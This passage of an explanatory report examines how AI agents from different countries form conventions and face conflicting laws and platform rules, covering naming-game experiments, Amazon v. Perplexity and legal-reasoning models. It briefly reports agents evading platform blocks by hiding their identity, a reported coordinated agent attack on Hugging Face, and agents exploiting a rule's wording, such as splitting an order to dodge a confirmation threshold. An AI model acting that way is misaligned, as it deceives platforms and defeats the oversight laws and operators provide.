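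A marketplace could unintentionally produce the same feedback by recommending the partners a firm has had the smoothest deals with. This is an inference from the mechanism, since the agents were choosing meaningless labels.

Groups also didn't always keep an agreement once they reached it. Groups using the 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 reached agreement in all 72 comparable runs and later lost it every time. Groups using the 32-billion version lost it in three runs. The smaller model gave too much weight to its latest experience. After four records of one label and then one of another, it favoured the newer label 68.6 percent of the time, compared with 2.7 percent for the larger model.

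### Why matching behaviour doesn't prove a norm

If all the sales agents on a marketplace disclose defects, they may share a norm of honesty, or each may be copying the others. The difference shows only when one of them stops disclosing. According to *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), researchers generally reserve "norm" for a convention that people back with social pressure or the threat of sanctions. A naming game has neither, because an agent that picks the wrong letter loses points but nobody disapproves.

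Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, tried to measure the missing part. Twelve agents, in groups of four, played a shared-pool game like the earlier one. Each agent could contribute up to 10 points per round. The game multiplied the pool by 1.6 and split it equally within the group, so each contributed point returned only 0.4 to its contributor. After every round, the researchers privately asked each agent what others typically contribute and what contribution is acceptable. They also switched off features such as group discussion and the choice of partners by reputation to see what effect each had.

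The agents came to agree on what was typical and, less closely, on what was acceptable. For most models, an agent that had given less than it called acceptable tended to give more in the next round. GPT-4o-mini was an exception. Its contributions rose and fell with those of others, but its stated view of what was acceptable had no detectable effect on them, and about a quarter of the time it gave no such view. A group of GPT-4o-mini agents could therefore look as cooperative as a group of another model even if a norm did little to guide what its agents gave.

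Agents that had to state their expectations also contributed between 0.58 and 1.39 points more, depending on the model, because their replies became part of the next prompt. The study is more useful as evidence that identical behaviour can have different causes than as a measurement of norms in agents that nobody questions.

### Two settled groups in contact

The most useful experiment for understanding agents from different countries would let two groups settle on different conventions and then bring them together. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment with language models. Experiments with committed agents are a poor substitute because those agents never adapt, whereas both groups could adapt in a real encounter.

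An invented example suggests what to look for. Suppose 18 agents write the day first and 6 write the month first, and a marketplace then pairs all 24 at random. The chance that a pair disagrees is

(2 × 18 × 6) / (24 × 23) ≈ 39%

A month-first agent meets a day-first agent 78 percent of the time (18 of its 23 possible partners), while a day-first agent meets a month-first agent 26 percent of the time. If all the agents adapt equally readily, the smaller, month-first group should switch to the larger group's date format. But a model with a strong collective bias could make the larger group switch instead, as when one committed agent in 48 was enough to change the convention of a Llama 3 group.

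The closest tests mix participants that differ from the start. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the share of AI agents in groups of people. Groups with few agents settled on the people's expressions and groups with many settled on the agents', while a middling share disrupted agreement. The agents had an advantage because they began with similar expressions and changed them little, whereas people at first resisted a partner they took for an AI and then gradually conformed.

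Saab and Abdallah mixed model families, including Qwen and Yi, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI. The table combines four ways of pairing agents and leaves out the rule that favours similar partners.

| Group of ten agents with memory | Runs that ever agreed | Runs that agreed throughout the last 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 in three sizes | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| The same, with two agents replaced by TinyLlama | 9 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
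| The same, with two agents replaced by Yi | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Groups made up only of Yi agents reached agreement in 17 of 18 comparable runs. In another mixed group, the agents repeatedly split eight to two by model family. The Yi agents saw other families' labels about a thousand times and adopted them in at most 3 percent of cases, so more contact alone would not have led them to agree with the others. Saab and Abdallah ran each arrangement only three times, and the agents started with no conventions.

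A newcomer to a settled group can also copy habits that aren't part of the group's conventions. In *Reading the Room* (2026), an agent joined a community with a rule, such as including a smiley face in every message. It often also copied individual members' quirks, such as writing in lowercase, even when it could describe the actual rule correctly. A German agent new to a Chinese marketplace might similarly mistake one supplier's habit for local custom.

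### What this means for national blocs

The experiments make it plausible that Chinese and American agents could develop somewhat different habits. Agents that deal mostly with one another can form their own conventions, and a platform can keep groups apart by how it pairs agents. If most trade stays within a country, some of those conventions could be national.

But no published experiment seems to have mixed models by country to test this. Most don't mix models at all. For instance, *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) covers five models and five languages but never pairs two different models. The lasting split that Saab and Abdallah found was partly between Qwen and Yi, which are both Chinese. *Not a Monolith* (2026) had models from four Chinese laboratories write strategies for the prisoner's dilemma and found that the models differed too much to count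 as a bloc. A shared language might still make agents behave more alike, since Huynh and colleagues found that language can change an agent's strategy.

Evidence from outside simulations is even scarcer. Passaro and colleagues mention an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and together attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Real agents can evidently coordinate on a large scale, but these agents all belonged to one company and worked on the same benchmark.

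As in most simulations, these agents had no law to obey and no operator, and they could lose only points. A law could turn an ordinary agent into a committed one. Under the invented German law on confirming large orders, agents of German firms couldn't stop confirming them after a few failed deals, and other agents might start confirming in order to trade with them. If the invented Chinese law on automatic settlement applied too, both groups would be committed and neither could get the other to switch, however the marketplace paired them. None of these experiments tested groups with such legal duties.

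Operators, however, could end some splits quickly. A firm that lost a shipment because of a misread date would probably write the correct format into its agent's instructions the same day, so some splits that last in a simulation would be short-lived in business. But the firm must first notice the problem, which is hard if the only sign is a shorter list of suppliers.

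## How platforms set rules for agents from many countries

The Singapore marketplace could have prevented the misread date in the Shenzhen order by having its order form accept only dates with the month written out. Every agent would then have had to use that format, whatever it had learned elsewhere, and no operator would have had to lose a shipment before the problem was fixed.

Platforms set rules for agents through contracts. Operators accept a platform's terms when they open an account, and the platform can suspend them for breaking those terms. The US law firm FBT Gibbons calls this "private regulation delivered through contract", because platforms write the terms themselves, seldom negotiate and usually keep the right to change them. One purchase can also fall under contracts that conflict. For example, a shopper's contract with the company that provides a shopping agent may allow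 automatic purchases, while the shop accepts only orders that a human starts.

A marketplace whose agents' operators come from countries with different laws can apply the strictest rule to everyone, vary the rules by country, set them for each pair of agents, or exclude some agents. It can't override the law, but it can make a lawful deal practical, for example with a button that lets a manager in Stuttgart confirm an order in advance.

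### The strictest rule for everyone

Under the invented German law from the marketplace game, a person has to confirm every order above 30,000 euros. The marketplace could demand this of all buyers, including a Thai firm that orders from a Mexican one. Suppose it handles 1,000 orders of that size a week, 100 of them from German buyers, and each confirmation takes 15 euros' worth of a manager's time. Finding out which buyers are German would cost the marketplace 4,000 euros a week.

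| Who has to confirm | Cost to the marketplace | Cost to buyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every buyer | 0 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| German buyers only | 4,000 | 1,500 | 5,500 |

The single rule costs almost three times as much in total, but the marketplace pays none of it. Buyers outside Germany pay 13,500 euros a week to comply with a law that doesn't bind them. They can protect themselves mainly by leaving the marketplace. If it earns 400 euros per order, losing ten orders a week would cancel what it saves.

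A marketplace can't always satisfy every law by adopting the strictest rule, because one law may require what another forbids, as in the earlier example of the logs. A strict rule can also exclude people by accident. The invented Chinese law requires automatic settlement once the agents have accepted an order, so a marketplace that made everyone wait for a human at that point would lose the Shenzhen supplier.

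### The Brussels effect

Companies sometimes apply EU rules outside the EU. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. A company that has to meet an EU standard for its European customers may find it cheaper to make one product for the whole world than two. Foreign governments don't have to adopt the rule for this to happen, but companies that already comply may lobby for it in their home countries so that local rivals face the same costs.

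Bradford argued that this happens only if the EU market is too valuable for a company to give up and the EU is willing and able to enforce strict rules. The rules must also apply to something that can't easily leave the EU, such as consumers rather than capital, and the company must find it difficult or expensive to treat its European business separately.

The last condition explains why some rules for agents should spread more easily than others. A developer that makes its sales agent disclose in its first message that it is an AI has little reason to remove that sentence for buyers in Houston. Contract terms are easier to vary by country. Since 2020, the EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation has required platforms to give at least 15 days' notice of new terms, and 30 days' notice with reasons before they close a business's account. Yet according to FBT Gibbons, standard platform agreements,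 including Amazon's terms for sellers' software and Apple's for developers, usually allow suspension with little or no notice. American merchants have no comparable law, and the companies have evidently not chosen to extend the European protections to them.

FBT Gibbons still recommends the European standard as a benchmark for companies that operate in several jurisdictions. This is advice to clients and doesn't show what platforms do.

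The Regulation would not protect anyone in the Shenzhen order either. It covers businesses established in the EU that use a platform to sell to consumers there. The supplier is not in the EU, and the pump maker is the buyer.

The effect also fails when companies leave the European market, or when the EU weakens or delays its rules. Few developers will apply the AI Act's high-risk duties worldwide before the EU requires them, and the Omnibus has postponed that requirement by a year or more.

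### Different rules for different countries

The marketplace could instead ask operators where they are registered and require confirmation only from German buyers. It would have to pay for the checks and for lawyers who keep up with each country's law. Buyers would be subject only to their own country's rules, as long as every operator answered honestly.

Some firms would have a reason not to register in their home country. A Stuttgart pump maker, for example, could open its account through a Dutch subsidiary, and its agent could then place large orders without confirmation. If German law applied to those orders anyway, the pump maker would be breaking it, and the marketplace would be helping without knowing it. German competitors that registered honestly would still have to confirm their large orders.

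An extract from a company register proves only where the operator has its seat. The purchasing agent runs in an Irish data centre and takes its instructions from an employee in Brno, and either fact could matter under some country's law. The server's network address would point to Ireland, which is probably the least useful of the three locations.

A platform may not know that a customer is an agent. In its lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity, Amazon argued that it couldn't distinguish Perplexity's shopping agent from a human because the agent didn't identify itself, according to a commentary on the legal website Mondaq. Digital credentials could help platforms recognize agents, but only if operators have a reason to use them.

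### Rules fitted to each pair

Rules by country also don't settle what happens when the buyer and seller come from different countries. If both invented laws apply and the marketplace holds each firm to its own country's rule, the order fails. The marketplace could look for a procedure that satisfies both laws, such as confirmation in advance.

A platform with operators from 30 countries has 900 possible combinations of buyer's and seller's country, and 27,000 if a carrier from any of the 30 takes part. Lawyers couldn't review them all, but they wouldn't need to if software could compare one list of duties per country and flag the contradictions. Somebody would still have to write and update the 30 lists. A marketplace would probably start with Germany and China, and a supplier in Laos might wait years for its country's list.

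Fitted rules depend on accurate information about each operator's legal duties. If a law requires "reasonable" supervision, software can't tell whether a particular procedure is enough. An operator might also invent a duty to get the procedure it prefers. Rules that suit both firms may still be bad for someone else, such as the engineer in Shenzhen whose name is in the log. If the marketplace lets each pair choose freely, the agents could agree to keep that name for ten years because neither firm has a reason to object.

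### Keeping agents out

Exclusion is usually the easiest option for the marketplace to set up. It doesn't have to study Chinese law if it accepts no Chinese firms. But the excluded firms lose customers, and the remaining firms lose possible partners. If 1,000 firms can all trade with one another and the marketplace removes 20 percent of them, the number of possible pairs falls by 36 percent, from 499,500 to 319,600.

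In the clearest published examples, platforms set rules for particular companies rather than whole countries. In August 2025, Amazon added bots to the file that lists which ones should stay away from its site. According to Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025), the additions included bots from Meta and Google in the United States, Huawei in China and Mistral in France, so Amazon was evidently not sorting them by nationality. These bots collect web pages and don't place orders, and the file keeps them out only if their developers choose to respect it.

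A platform can sue a company, even a foreign one, that ignores its wishes. Reddit has sued Oxylabs for allegedly collecting its data without permission. Koenig (2026) reported in *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims* that in December 2026 a federal judge in New York kept Oxylabs in the case even though it is based in Lithuania. The case is about data collection, but a foreign company that offers AI agents could face the same kind of lawsuit.

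### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most important case on excluding agents is between two American companies. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, whose AI assistant can shop for its user. About a year before the lawsuit, Amazon had reportedly asked Perplexity to keep its agents out of the store. Perplexity agreed but later began sending them again through Comet, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025). Perplexity also declined to have the assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it.

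In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* quotes her finding that the Comet assistant enters accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". She held that the user's permission did not override Amazon's refusal.

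According to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*, she relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 case about a company that kept using Facebook accounts, with their owners' consent, after Facebook told it to stop. The judges in that case compared the company to a man who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank can ban him from the building even though his friend agreed to let him open the box. Perplexity objected that this reasoning would let any platform block outside agents, whatever its users wanted.

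The injunction never took effect. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, first suspended it and then cancelled it on August 4, 2026. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the outcome depended on how the software works:

1. The user gives the assistant a task, such as finding a product.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
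3. The servers analyse them and return instructions for navigating the site.
4. The browser on the user's own device sends the requests to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. The hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization. The judges held that "whoever" means a person and that Perplexity's assistant is a tool, so it was the shopper who accessed Amazon. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make shoppers criminals for using an AI browser.

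The appeals court decided that Perplexity hadn't accessed the store, so it didn't rule on whether a user's permission overrides a platform's ban. As McCarthy (2026) points out in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, *Power Ventures* remains good law. A developer whose agent runs in its own data centre and contacts Amazon from there could easily lose the same case. The purchasing agent in the Shenzhen order, for example, runs on a server in Ireland rather than in a user's browser.

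The court also left Amazon free to control access through its terms of service, which can be effective. In an earlier case, the Ninth Circuit held that hiQ, an analytics company, had probably not violated the hacking law by collecting public LinkedIn profiles. But a lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban. Relying on terms of service may shift the risk to shoppers, however, since they are the ones who accepted Amazon's terms.

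MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit denied Amazon's request for a rehearing on September 10. Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that on December 1 the trial judge dismissed part of the amended complaint but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. The device could matter if the assistant contacts Amazon differently on a phone. No court has yet issued a final judgment.

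Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant, without waiting for a court ruling. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that over a weekend in September 2026, some people using Muse to shop on Amazon began to see a message that an unauthorised agent was breaking terms they had accepted. Meta had refused to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and seemed to store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse couldn't see passwords.

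The August ruling interprets American statutes, so it does not settle what Amazon may do abroad. A German court would have to decide under other laws whether Comet may shop in Amazon's German store.

### WhatsApp and the European Commission

Competition law can limit a platform's power to exclude rivals. In 2025, Meta adopted new terms for businesses on WhatsApp, its messaging service, that kept rival companies from offering their AI assistants there. Users would have had only Meta's own assistant. The European Commission opened an investigation, and Meta offered to let rivals back in for a fee.

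The Commission rejected the fee as too high for competitors to survive. On June 9, 2026, it ordered Meta to restore free access within five days while the investigation continues (Stan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp AI rival access in 5 days*). The order can last until June 2029, and Meta risks a fine of up to 10 percent of its annual revenue if it disobeys (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta announced an appeal, arguing that some of the world's largest companies would get a product for free while many European businesses pay for it.

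The Commission has since published its full decision. According to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, Meta had argued that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that the assistants put too much pressure on its systems and that the fee gave rivals real access. The Commission rejected all three arguments. But the interim order is meant to prevent harm during the investigation, and the Commission hasn't yet decided whether Meta broke the law.

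The assistants in this case talk to people rather than to other companies' agents, but similar terms could determine whether a Stuttgart firm's agent can reach a supplier that does business through WhatsApp.

The order also shows why a platform may apply a European rule only in Europe. The Commission has no authority over WhatsApp in Kenya, and WhatsApp accounts are linked to phone numbers with country codes. Meta could therefore give a French AI company free access to users in Spain and charge it for users in Kenya. Extending free access to each additional country would cost Meta money, so it lacks the main incentive behind the Brussels effect.

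### Networks for agents only

Most agents on Amazon and WhatsApp deal with sites or people, while agents on an agent-only network such as Moltbook mainly read and answer one another. Lee and colleagues argue that agents that only meet on the open internet don't form a society, because they have no common rules or way to settle disputes. A platform can provide both, for example by requiring disclosure or penalising manipulation, but they think no existing network is yet a full agent society.

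Rules that work for a few agents may fail for many. For example, if a platform has agents take turns speaking, some may learn to flood the channel before others can use it. But very strict rules leave agents little room to behave in ways worth studying.

The agent forum Moltbook is weak evidence of how agents from different countries interact. Such agents may well have met there, but a post doesn't show where the agent's operator is, and its language is little help because German and Chinese operators can both use English. Posting on a forum is also a weaker test of how agents interact than placing an order, because nobody has to deliver anything and agents that disagree can stop replying.

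### Should platforms write the rules?

The most obvious advantage of platform rules is speed. Amazon blocked Muse within days, whereas its lawsuit against Perplexity had been going for more than a year when the judge decided which of the amended claims could continue. A year is far too long to wait when agents are doing damage. A platform can also apply one rule to firms from 30 countries without a treaty, and it can see patterns that no single operator sees. Lee and colleagues suggest that if a few well-funded agents keep taking all the delivery slots, the platform could cap how many each may take.

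When platforms change their rules quickly, they can hurt firms that depend on them. FBT Gibbons recalls that Twitter and Reddit changed the terms and prices for access to their data in 2023 and ruined some companies that relied on it, apparently without breaching their contracts. American courts tend to assume that businesses understand what they sign and can go elsewhere, but a small merchant that makes most of its sales on Amazon often can't leave.

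Platforms also have commercial interests in the rules they set. Amazon earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, and a shopping agent can skip the advertisements. It has also tested its own agent, "Buy for Me", which buys from other brands' websites for customers in Amazon's app. Amazon's complaints about Comet and Muse may still be justified, because an agent that hides what it is and handles passwords is a security risk. But outsiders can't easily tell a security rule from one that protects advertising, especially when the same company writes and enforces the rules.

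Defenders of platforms reply that owners should be free to decide who uses their property. In a comment on the August ruling, posted below McCarthy's article, law professor Eric Goldman says website owners need the power to block hostile visitors but will claim more power than they need.

How much this matters depends on the rule. The marketplace gains nothing from preferring one date format to another, so there is little reason to object to its choice. Choosing between human confirmation and automatic settlement is harder, because either choice favours some operators over others, and the marketplace may earn more from one group. The most troubling rules are those that decide who can join the platform, when the platform offers a competing agent and its customers have no alternative platform.

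Even when a marketplace has many rivals, it responds mainly to its customers. The pump maker can move to another marketplace if it dislikes the terms, but the engineer in Shenzhen never had an account, so the marketplace loses no business if she complains.

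## How an agent could work out which rules to follow

A marketplace's terms don't tell the Stuttgart firm's agent which countries' laws apply to an order. If the firm wants its agent to trade lawfully without a lawyer watching, the agent needs a way to work this out before it accepts an offer. It would have to:

1. Identify the parties and places, including the operators, anyone named in the records, and where the goods, servers and money are.
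2. Find the candidate laws, meaning those of every legal regime that has a plausible link to the deal.
3. Decide which of those laws apply, to whom and to which part of the deal.
4. Check for conflicts by looking for a way to complete the deal that satisfies every applicable law.
5. Rank or reconcile the duties if it finds no such way. One law may give way to another or contain an exception, or the parties may be able to change the deal.
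6. Act, ask its operator or decline.

An operator can do much of this in advance. The firm's lawyers could go through the first five steps once for Chinese suppliers of metal parts and write a page of instructions from the result. The agent would then need the whole procedure only for deals the page doesn't cover, such as an order from Peru.

### Laws as limits on what agents may do

In the 1990s, the computer scientists Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz studied "social laws" for artificial agents. For example, robots that carry goods around a warehouse laid out as a grid will collide if they have no rules, and they will get little done if they negotiate every crossing. A designer can instead forbid some moves in advance, such as by making the aisles one-way. A useful social law prevents collisions but still lets every robot get where it needs to go. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding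 such a law is NP-complete in general, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

The earlier test for a conflict of duties also treats national laws as limits on what the parties can do. But while the warehouse has one designer, who can check that every robot still gets through, the German and Chinese legislatures write their rules separately, and neither has to check whether a pump maker can still buy housings from Shenzhen.

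### When one country's law calls on another's

Each state has its own rules, called private international law, for deciding which court hears a cross-border dispute, which law governs it and whether to enforce foreign judgments. In *The modular logic of private international law*, Phan Minh Dung and Sartor (2011) proposed a model in which one legal system's reasoning can call on another's. They argued that the model might also help to govern agents from "differently regulated virtual societies" without a central regulator, a situation close to that of a shared marketplace.

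Rotolo and Sartor (2024), in *Logical Models for Private International Law*, explain the idea with a contract under which an Italian company has to deliver goods to a British one. The contract chooses US law. The Italian company acts in good faith but fails to deliver, and the British company sues. European rules send the case to an Italian judge, who has to apply the law that the parties chose. Here are the two countries' rules in simplified form:

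Italian rule: acted in good faith, failed to perform ⇒ not liable

US rule: failed to perform ⇒ liable

The two rules would give opposite results if the judge applied both. In the modular model, the judge first applies the rules on cross-border cases, which select US law. The judge then applies only the US rule and finds the Italian company liable.

Rotolo and Sartor doubt that judges can always keep the legal systems separate. If the Italian party is a public body and the Italian Constitution protects the official who acted for it, an Italian judge can hardly ignore the constitution because the contract names US law. States also have mandatory rules that apply whatever the parties choose, and courts can reject foreign rules that violate their own country's public policy. Under a doctrine called renvoi, a court may also have to consider the foreign country's rules on cross-border cases, which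 can point to yet another law.

A program therefore needs a way to handle conflicting rules. Rotolo and Sartor describe "credulous" systems, which may adopt either of two contradictory conclusions, and "sceptical" ones, which adopt neither unless one rule outranks the other. The sceptical design is safer for an agent that spends its operator's money, because the agent can ask for instructions when it reaches no conclusion.

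Calegari, Contissa and colleagues, in *Arg-tuProlog*, built a working modular program with separate modules for EU, Italian and Bulgarian law. In their example, someone sues Marius, who lives in Rome. The EU module calls the two national modules, and the program finds that the court in Rome has jurisdiction. If Marius's business is in Sofia instead of Rome, the program reports that the courts in both cities have jurisdiction. It can't choose between them unless somebody supplies a priority. (The example simplifies EU law, which normally lets national rules decide this only for defendants who live outside the EU.)

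A purchasing agent would have more to do than the judge in these examples, who already sits in a particular country. The agent doesn't know which court would hear a dispute, so it would have to repeat the analysis for each one that might. A German court and a Chinese court could reach different answers.

### Replaying a deal under two laws

A program can look for conflicts between two countries' laws by applying both to the same deal. *Detecting Conflicts in Legal Systems* (Li, Balke and colleagues, 2013) does this for a British software provider and an Italian buyer who want their contract to set the compensation for poor performance in advance.

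The researchers represent each country's law as a program that keeps a list of legal facts, such as "there is a valid contract" or "the buyer must pay by Friday". Some rules in the program translate physical events into legal ones, so signing a paper in front of two witnesses may count as making a contract. Other rules then add facts to the list or remove them. The researchers give both programs the same sequence of events and compare the lists. They call any fact that appears on only one list a conflict.

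In this example, the Italian Civil Code allows a judge to reduce an excessive penalty, and the researchers found no such provision in British law. A company that knows this before it signs can include a clause on where the parties must bring claims. The method is practical because the companies need to know only the differences between British and Italian law that affect their planned deal. *Legal conflict detection in interacting legal systems* (Li, Balke and colleagues, 2013) describes the group's similar approach to European privacy law.

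But what Li and colleagues call a conflict may be only a difference between the laws. In the earlier example of two minimum periods for keeping records, the lists would differ starting in the seventh month, even though a firm can obey both laws. A purchasing agent would also need to search for a sequence of events that completes the deal without violating the rules in either program. The programs already record violations, so this looks feasible for a small deal.

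The harder part is writing the programs, because somebody has to translate each law into code and revise the code whenever the law changes.

### Why the usual priority rules fail between countries

Lawyers have standard rules for clashes within one legal system:

- A higher law prevails over a lower one, as a constitution does over a statute.
- A more specific law prevails over a more general one.
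- A later law prevails over an earlier one.

They don't help with the two invented laws from the marketplace game, the German one on confirming large orders and the Chinese one on automatic settlement.

Neither law overrides the other, because no constitution binds both countries. EU law can prevail over German law because Germany accepted the EU's authority when it joined, but China and Germany have no such arrangement for this order.

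Suppose the Chinese law applies only to metal parts, which makes it more specific than the German law. Within China, a court could reasonably infer that the legislature wanted an exception for metal parts. But the German legislature has made no such exception, and China can't create an exception to German law.

The rule that a later law overrides an earlier one works within a country because a legislature can change its own laws. It would make no sense between countries, because China could cancel the German law by passing a newer one, and Germany could then cancel the Chinese law by passing its own again.

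*A model-based approach to the automatic revision of secondary legislation* (Li, Balke and colleagues, 2013) studies an easier problem. When a change to a higher law creates a conflict with lower regulations, it is clear that the regulations have to change.

Private international law partly substitutes for a hierarchy. If the firms choose Singapore law in their contract, a court will often use that law to decide whether a late delivery is a breach. But they can't use the same clause to free the carrier from US sanctions or the supplier from Chinese limits on sending data abroad. When duties like these conflict, the agent has no rule for ranking them. It has to look for an exception or a different way to do the deal, or have its operator ask an authority for permission.

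### The procedure applied to the Shenzhen order

When the purchasing agent lists the parties and places in the Shenzhen order, it finds links to six countries. The laws that might apply are German, Czech, Irish, Chinese, US and Singapore law, as well as EU law.

The agent can probably set most of these laws aside when working out who must confirm the order. The invented German law covers buyers based in Germany, so it doesn't matter that the employee is in Brno. US sanctions law binds the carrier but doesn't cover confirmation. Singapore law may govern the marketplace's terms. That leaves the two invented laws. The order is for 42,400 dollars, which is above the German threshold of 30,000 euros unless a euro costs more than 1.41 dollars.

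The agent then considers ways to close the deal. Accepting without a manager breaks the German law, and waiting for a manager after acceptance breaks the Chinese one. The remaining option is the compromise suggested earlier, in which a manager confirms the deal in advance. To find out whether both laws allow this, the agent has to check their wording in two languages.

This kind of search can also turn up a loophole. The agent might propose splitting the purchase into two orders of 2,000 housings, so that each order is worth 21,200 dollars and falls below the threshold. A German court could well treat the split as an attempt to evade the law. Kolt and colleagues warn that AI systems may learn to follow a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. An agent told only to find a permitted way to close the deal has no reason to avoid splitting the order.

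The agent would do best to ask its operator. The firm requires a manager's approval for this order anyway, so the agent can include its reading of the two laws in the request with little extra work. If the manager's lawyers find that the Chinese law forbids confirmation in advance too, the agent declines.

### How reliable would a language model be?

A language model can read a statute without anyone turning it into code, which removes the main expense of the older systems, but the model may misread the statute. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) discusses where this is likely, though it covers judges' work and includes no tests of models.

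A model has to treat which court may hear a case and which law governs it as separate questions. Search tools can find the relevant regulations, but applying connecting factors, such as a person's habitual residence or the place where damage occurred, requires judgement. If the work is split among three agents, with one deciding the court, one deciding the law and one reviewing, each still has to make that judgement.

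Even the standard priority rules are difficult to apply within one country. A model can apply a special consumer law correctly only if it recognizes that the buyer is a consumer. It must also use the version of the law that was in force at the time. A model whose training data ends before July 2026, for example, would probably still give August 2026 as the start date for the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, which the EU has since postponed.

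Tests that cover only one legal regime can't show whether an agent can work out which country's law applies. According to Kolt and colleagues, several existing benchmarks focus on narrow areas such as the EU's data-protection law or the AI Act. An agent could get a perfect score on one of these and still apply European data-protection law to a sale between Peru and Chile. Kolt and colleagues call for tests of whether AI systems can identify the right jurisdiction.

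Small errors would add up. If an agent got each of the first five steps right 95 percent of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get all five right in 0.95⁵ ≈ 77 percent of deals. The 95 percent figure is invented, but any procedure with several steps has this problem.

Linna and Linna point out that a judge has to decide a case even when the law has a gap. An agent is luckier, since it can stop and ask. Suppose a question takes 15 euros' worth of a manager's time and a wrong guess costs the firm 5,000 euros. If the manager always knows the answer, asking pays whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above

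15 / 5,000 = 0.3%

A well-designed agent would therefore ask about nearly every unfamiliar deal. Managers who tire of the questions may tell it to guess more often. This calculation can't determine whether they should, because it treats breaking the law as just another downside to weigh.

### The Legal Context Protocol

An agent also needs to know what the parties agreed to. People who shop online click to accept terms of service, but an agent that orders through a direct connection may never open the page that displays them. The Legal Context Protocol (LCP) is an open technical standard meant to fix this. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a nonprofit that resolves disputes outside court, runs it together with Integra Ledger, a blockchain company. They plan to eventually transfer it to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects.

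Bridget McCormack, the AAA's president, explains how it works in the association's podcast episode *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* A seller or platform puts its legal terms in a known location, where an agent can find and verify them before a deal. The software then computes a hash of the terms, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text, and links it to the payment. If the Singapore marketplace later rewrote its rule that neither side can reverse an order, the pump maker and the supplier could still prove which version applied to the housings.

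McCormack says that LCP won't solve every legal problem in this market, and the episode's summary lists hallucinations, model mistakes and whether an agent had authority to make the deal as outside the protocol's scope. The protocol would help the purchasing agent find a clause that chooses Singapore law. It wouldn't help the agent discover that China restricts exports of personal data, because that rule applies even if the terms don't mention it. The AAA makes money from disputes, so it has an interest in terms that send them to arbitration, though it describes the protocol as non-commercial.

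Two agents can also read the same verified text differently. A hash proves that the contract contains the term "FOB", but not who bears the risk at sea. Other formats for machine-readable rules have a related weakness. De Vos, Fornara and colleagues note in *Policy Modeling and Reasoning in Sociotechnical Systems*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, that a standard language for policies on the use of digital goods is gaining users even though its statements have no formally defined meaning.

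### Whose law should an agent obey?

So far, the agent has followed the law because its operator wants it to. Kolt and colleagues argue that developers should build respect for the law into AI systems, an approach they call "legal alignment". In one version, an agent follows the rules that would bind a human who did the same thing, whether or not those rules legally cover the agent. For instance, it wouldn't make fraudulent claims about a product, because the law forbids human sellers from doing so. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) adds that agents are already subjects of law in practice, since whatever they do either complies with the law or violates it.

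Cullen O'Keefe and other supporters of "law-following AI" would change the law so that AI agents have legal duties of their own. This could create more conflicts between national laws. If China and Germany each placed duties directly on agents, a purchasing agent might have to obey laws that don't bind its operator.

Treating the agent like a human doesn't settle which country's law it should obey. A human buyer is in Stuttgart or in Brno, but the agent has a developer, an operator and a server in different countries. None of these locations is a good guide on its own. If agents obeyed their developers' law, German firms using American models would have agents that followed American rules. If they obeyed the law where the server is, an operator could change an agent's duties by moving it to a data centre in another country. The law of the people affected would protect them best, but the agent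 may not know who or where they are.

Kolt and colleagues suggest that an agent could determine the jurisdiction separately for each decision, using location data, information about its user or operator, and any agreement that names a governing law. Developers could give the agent an up-to-date database of each country's laws and put the rules for choosing among them in its instructions. This would leave most of the six-step procedure to the agent.

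Kolt and colleagues argue that agents should obey the law mainly because laws come from public institutions, which gives them more legitimacy than the specifications that companies write for AI behaviour with little outside scrutiny. Laws also change through established processes, so an agent that follows them can keep up with what a society wants. But they make the argument about legitimacy for democracies under the rule of law. An agent that trades across borders will also meet laws from governments that their citizens can't vote out, and by this argument it has much less reason to obey those.

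### When the law is unjust

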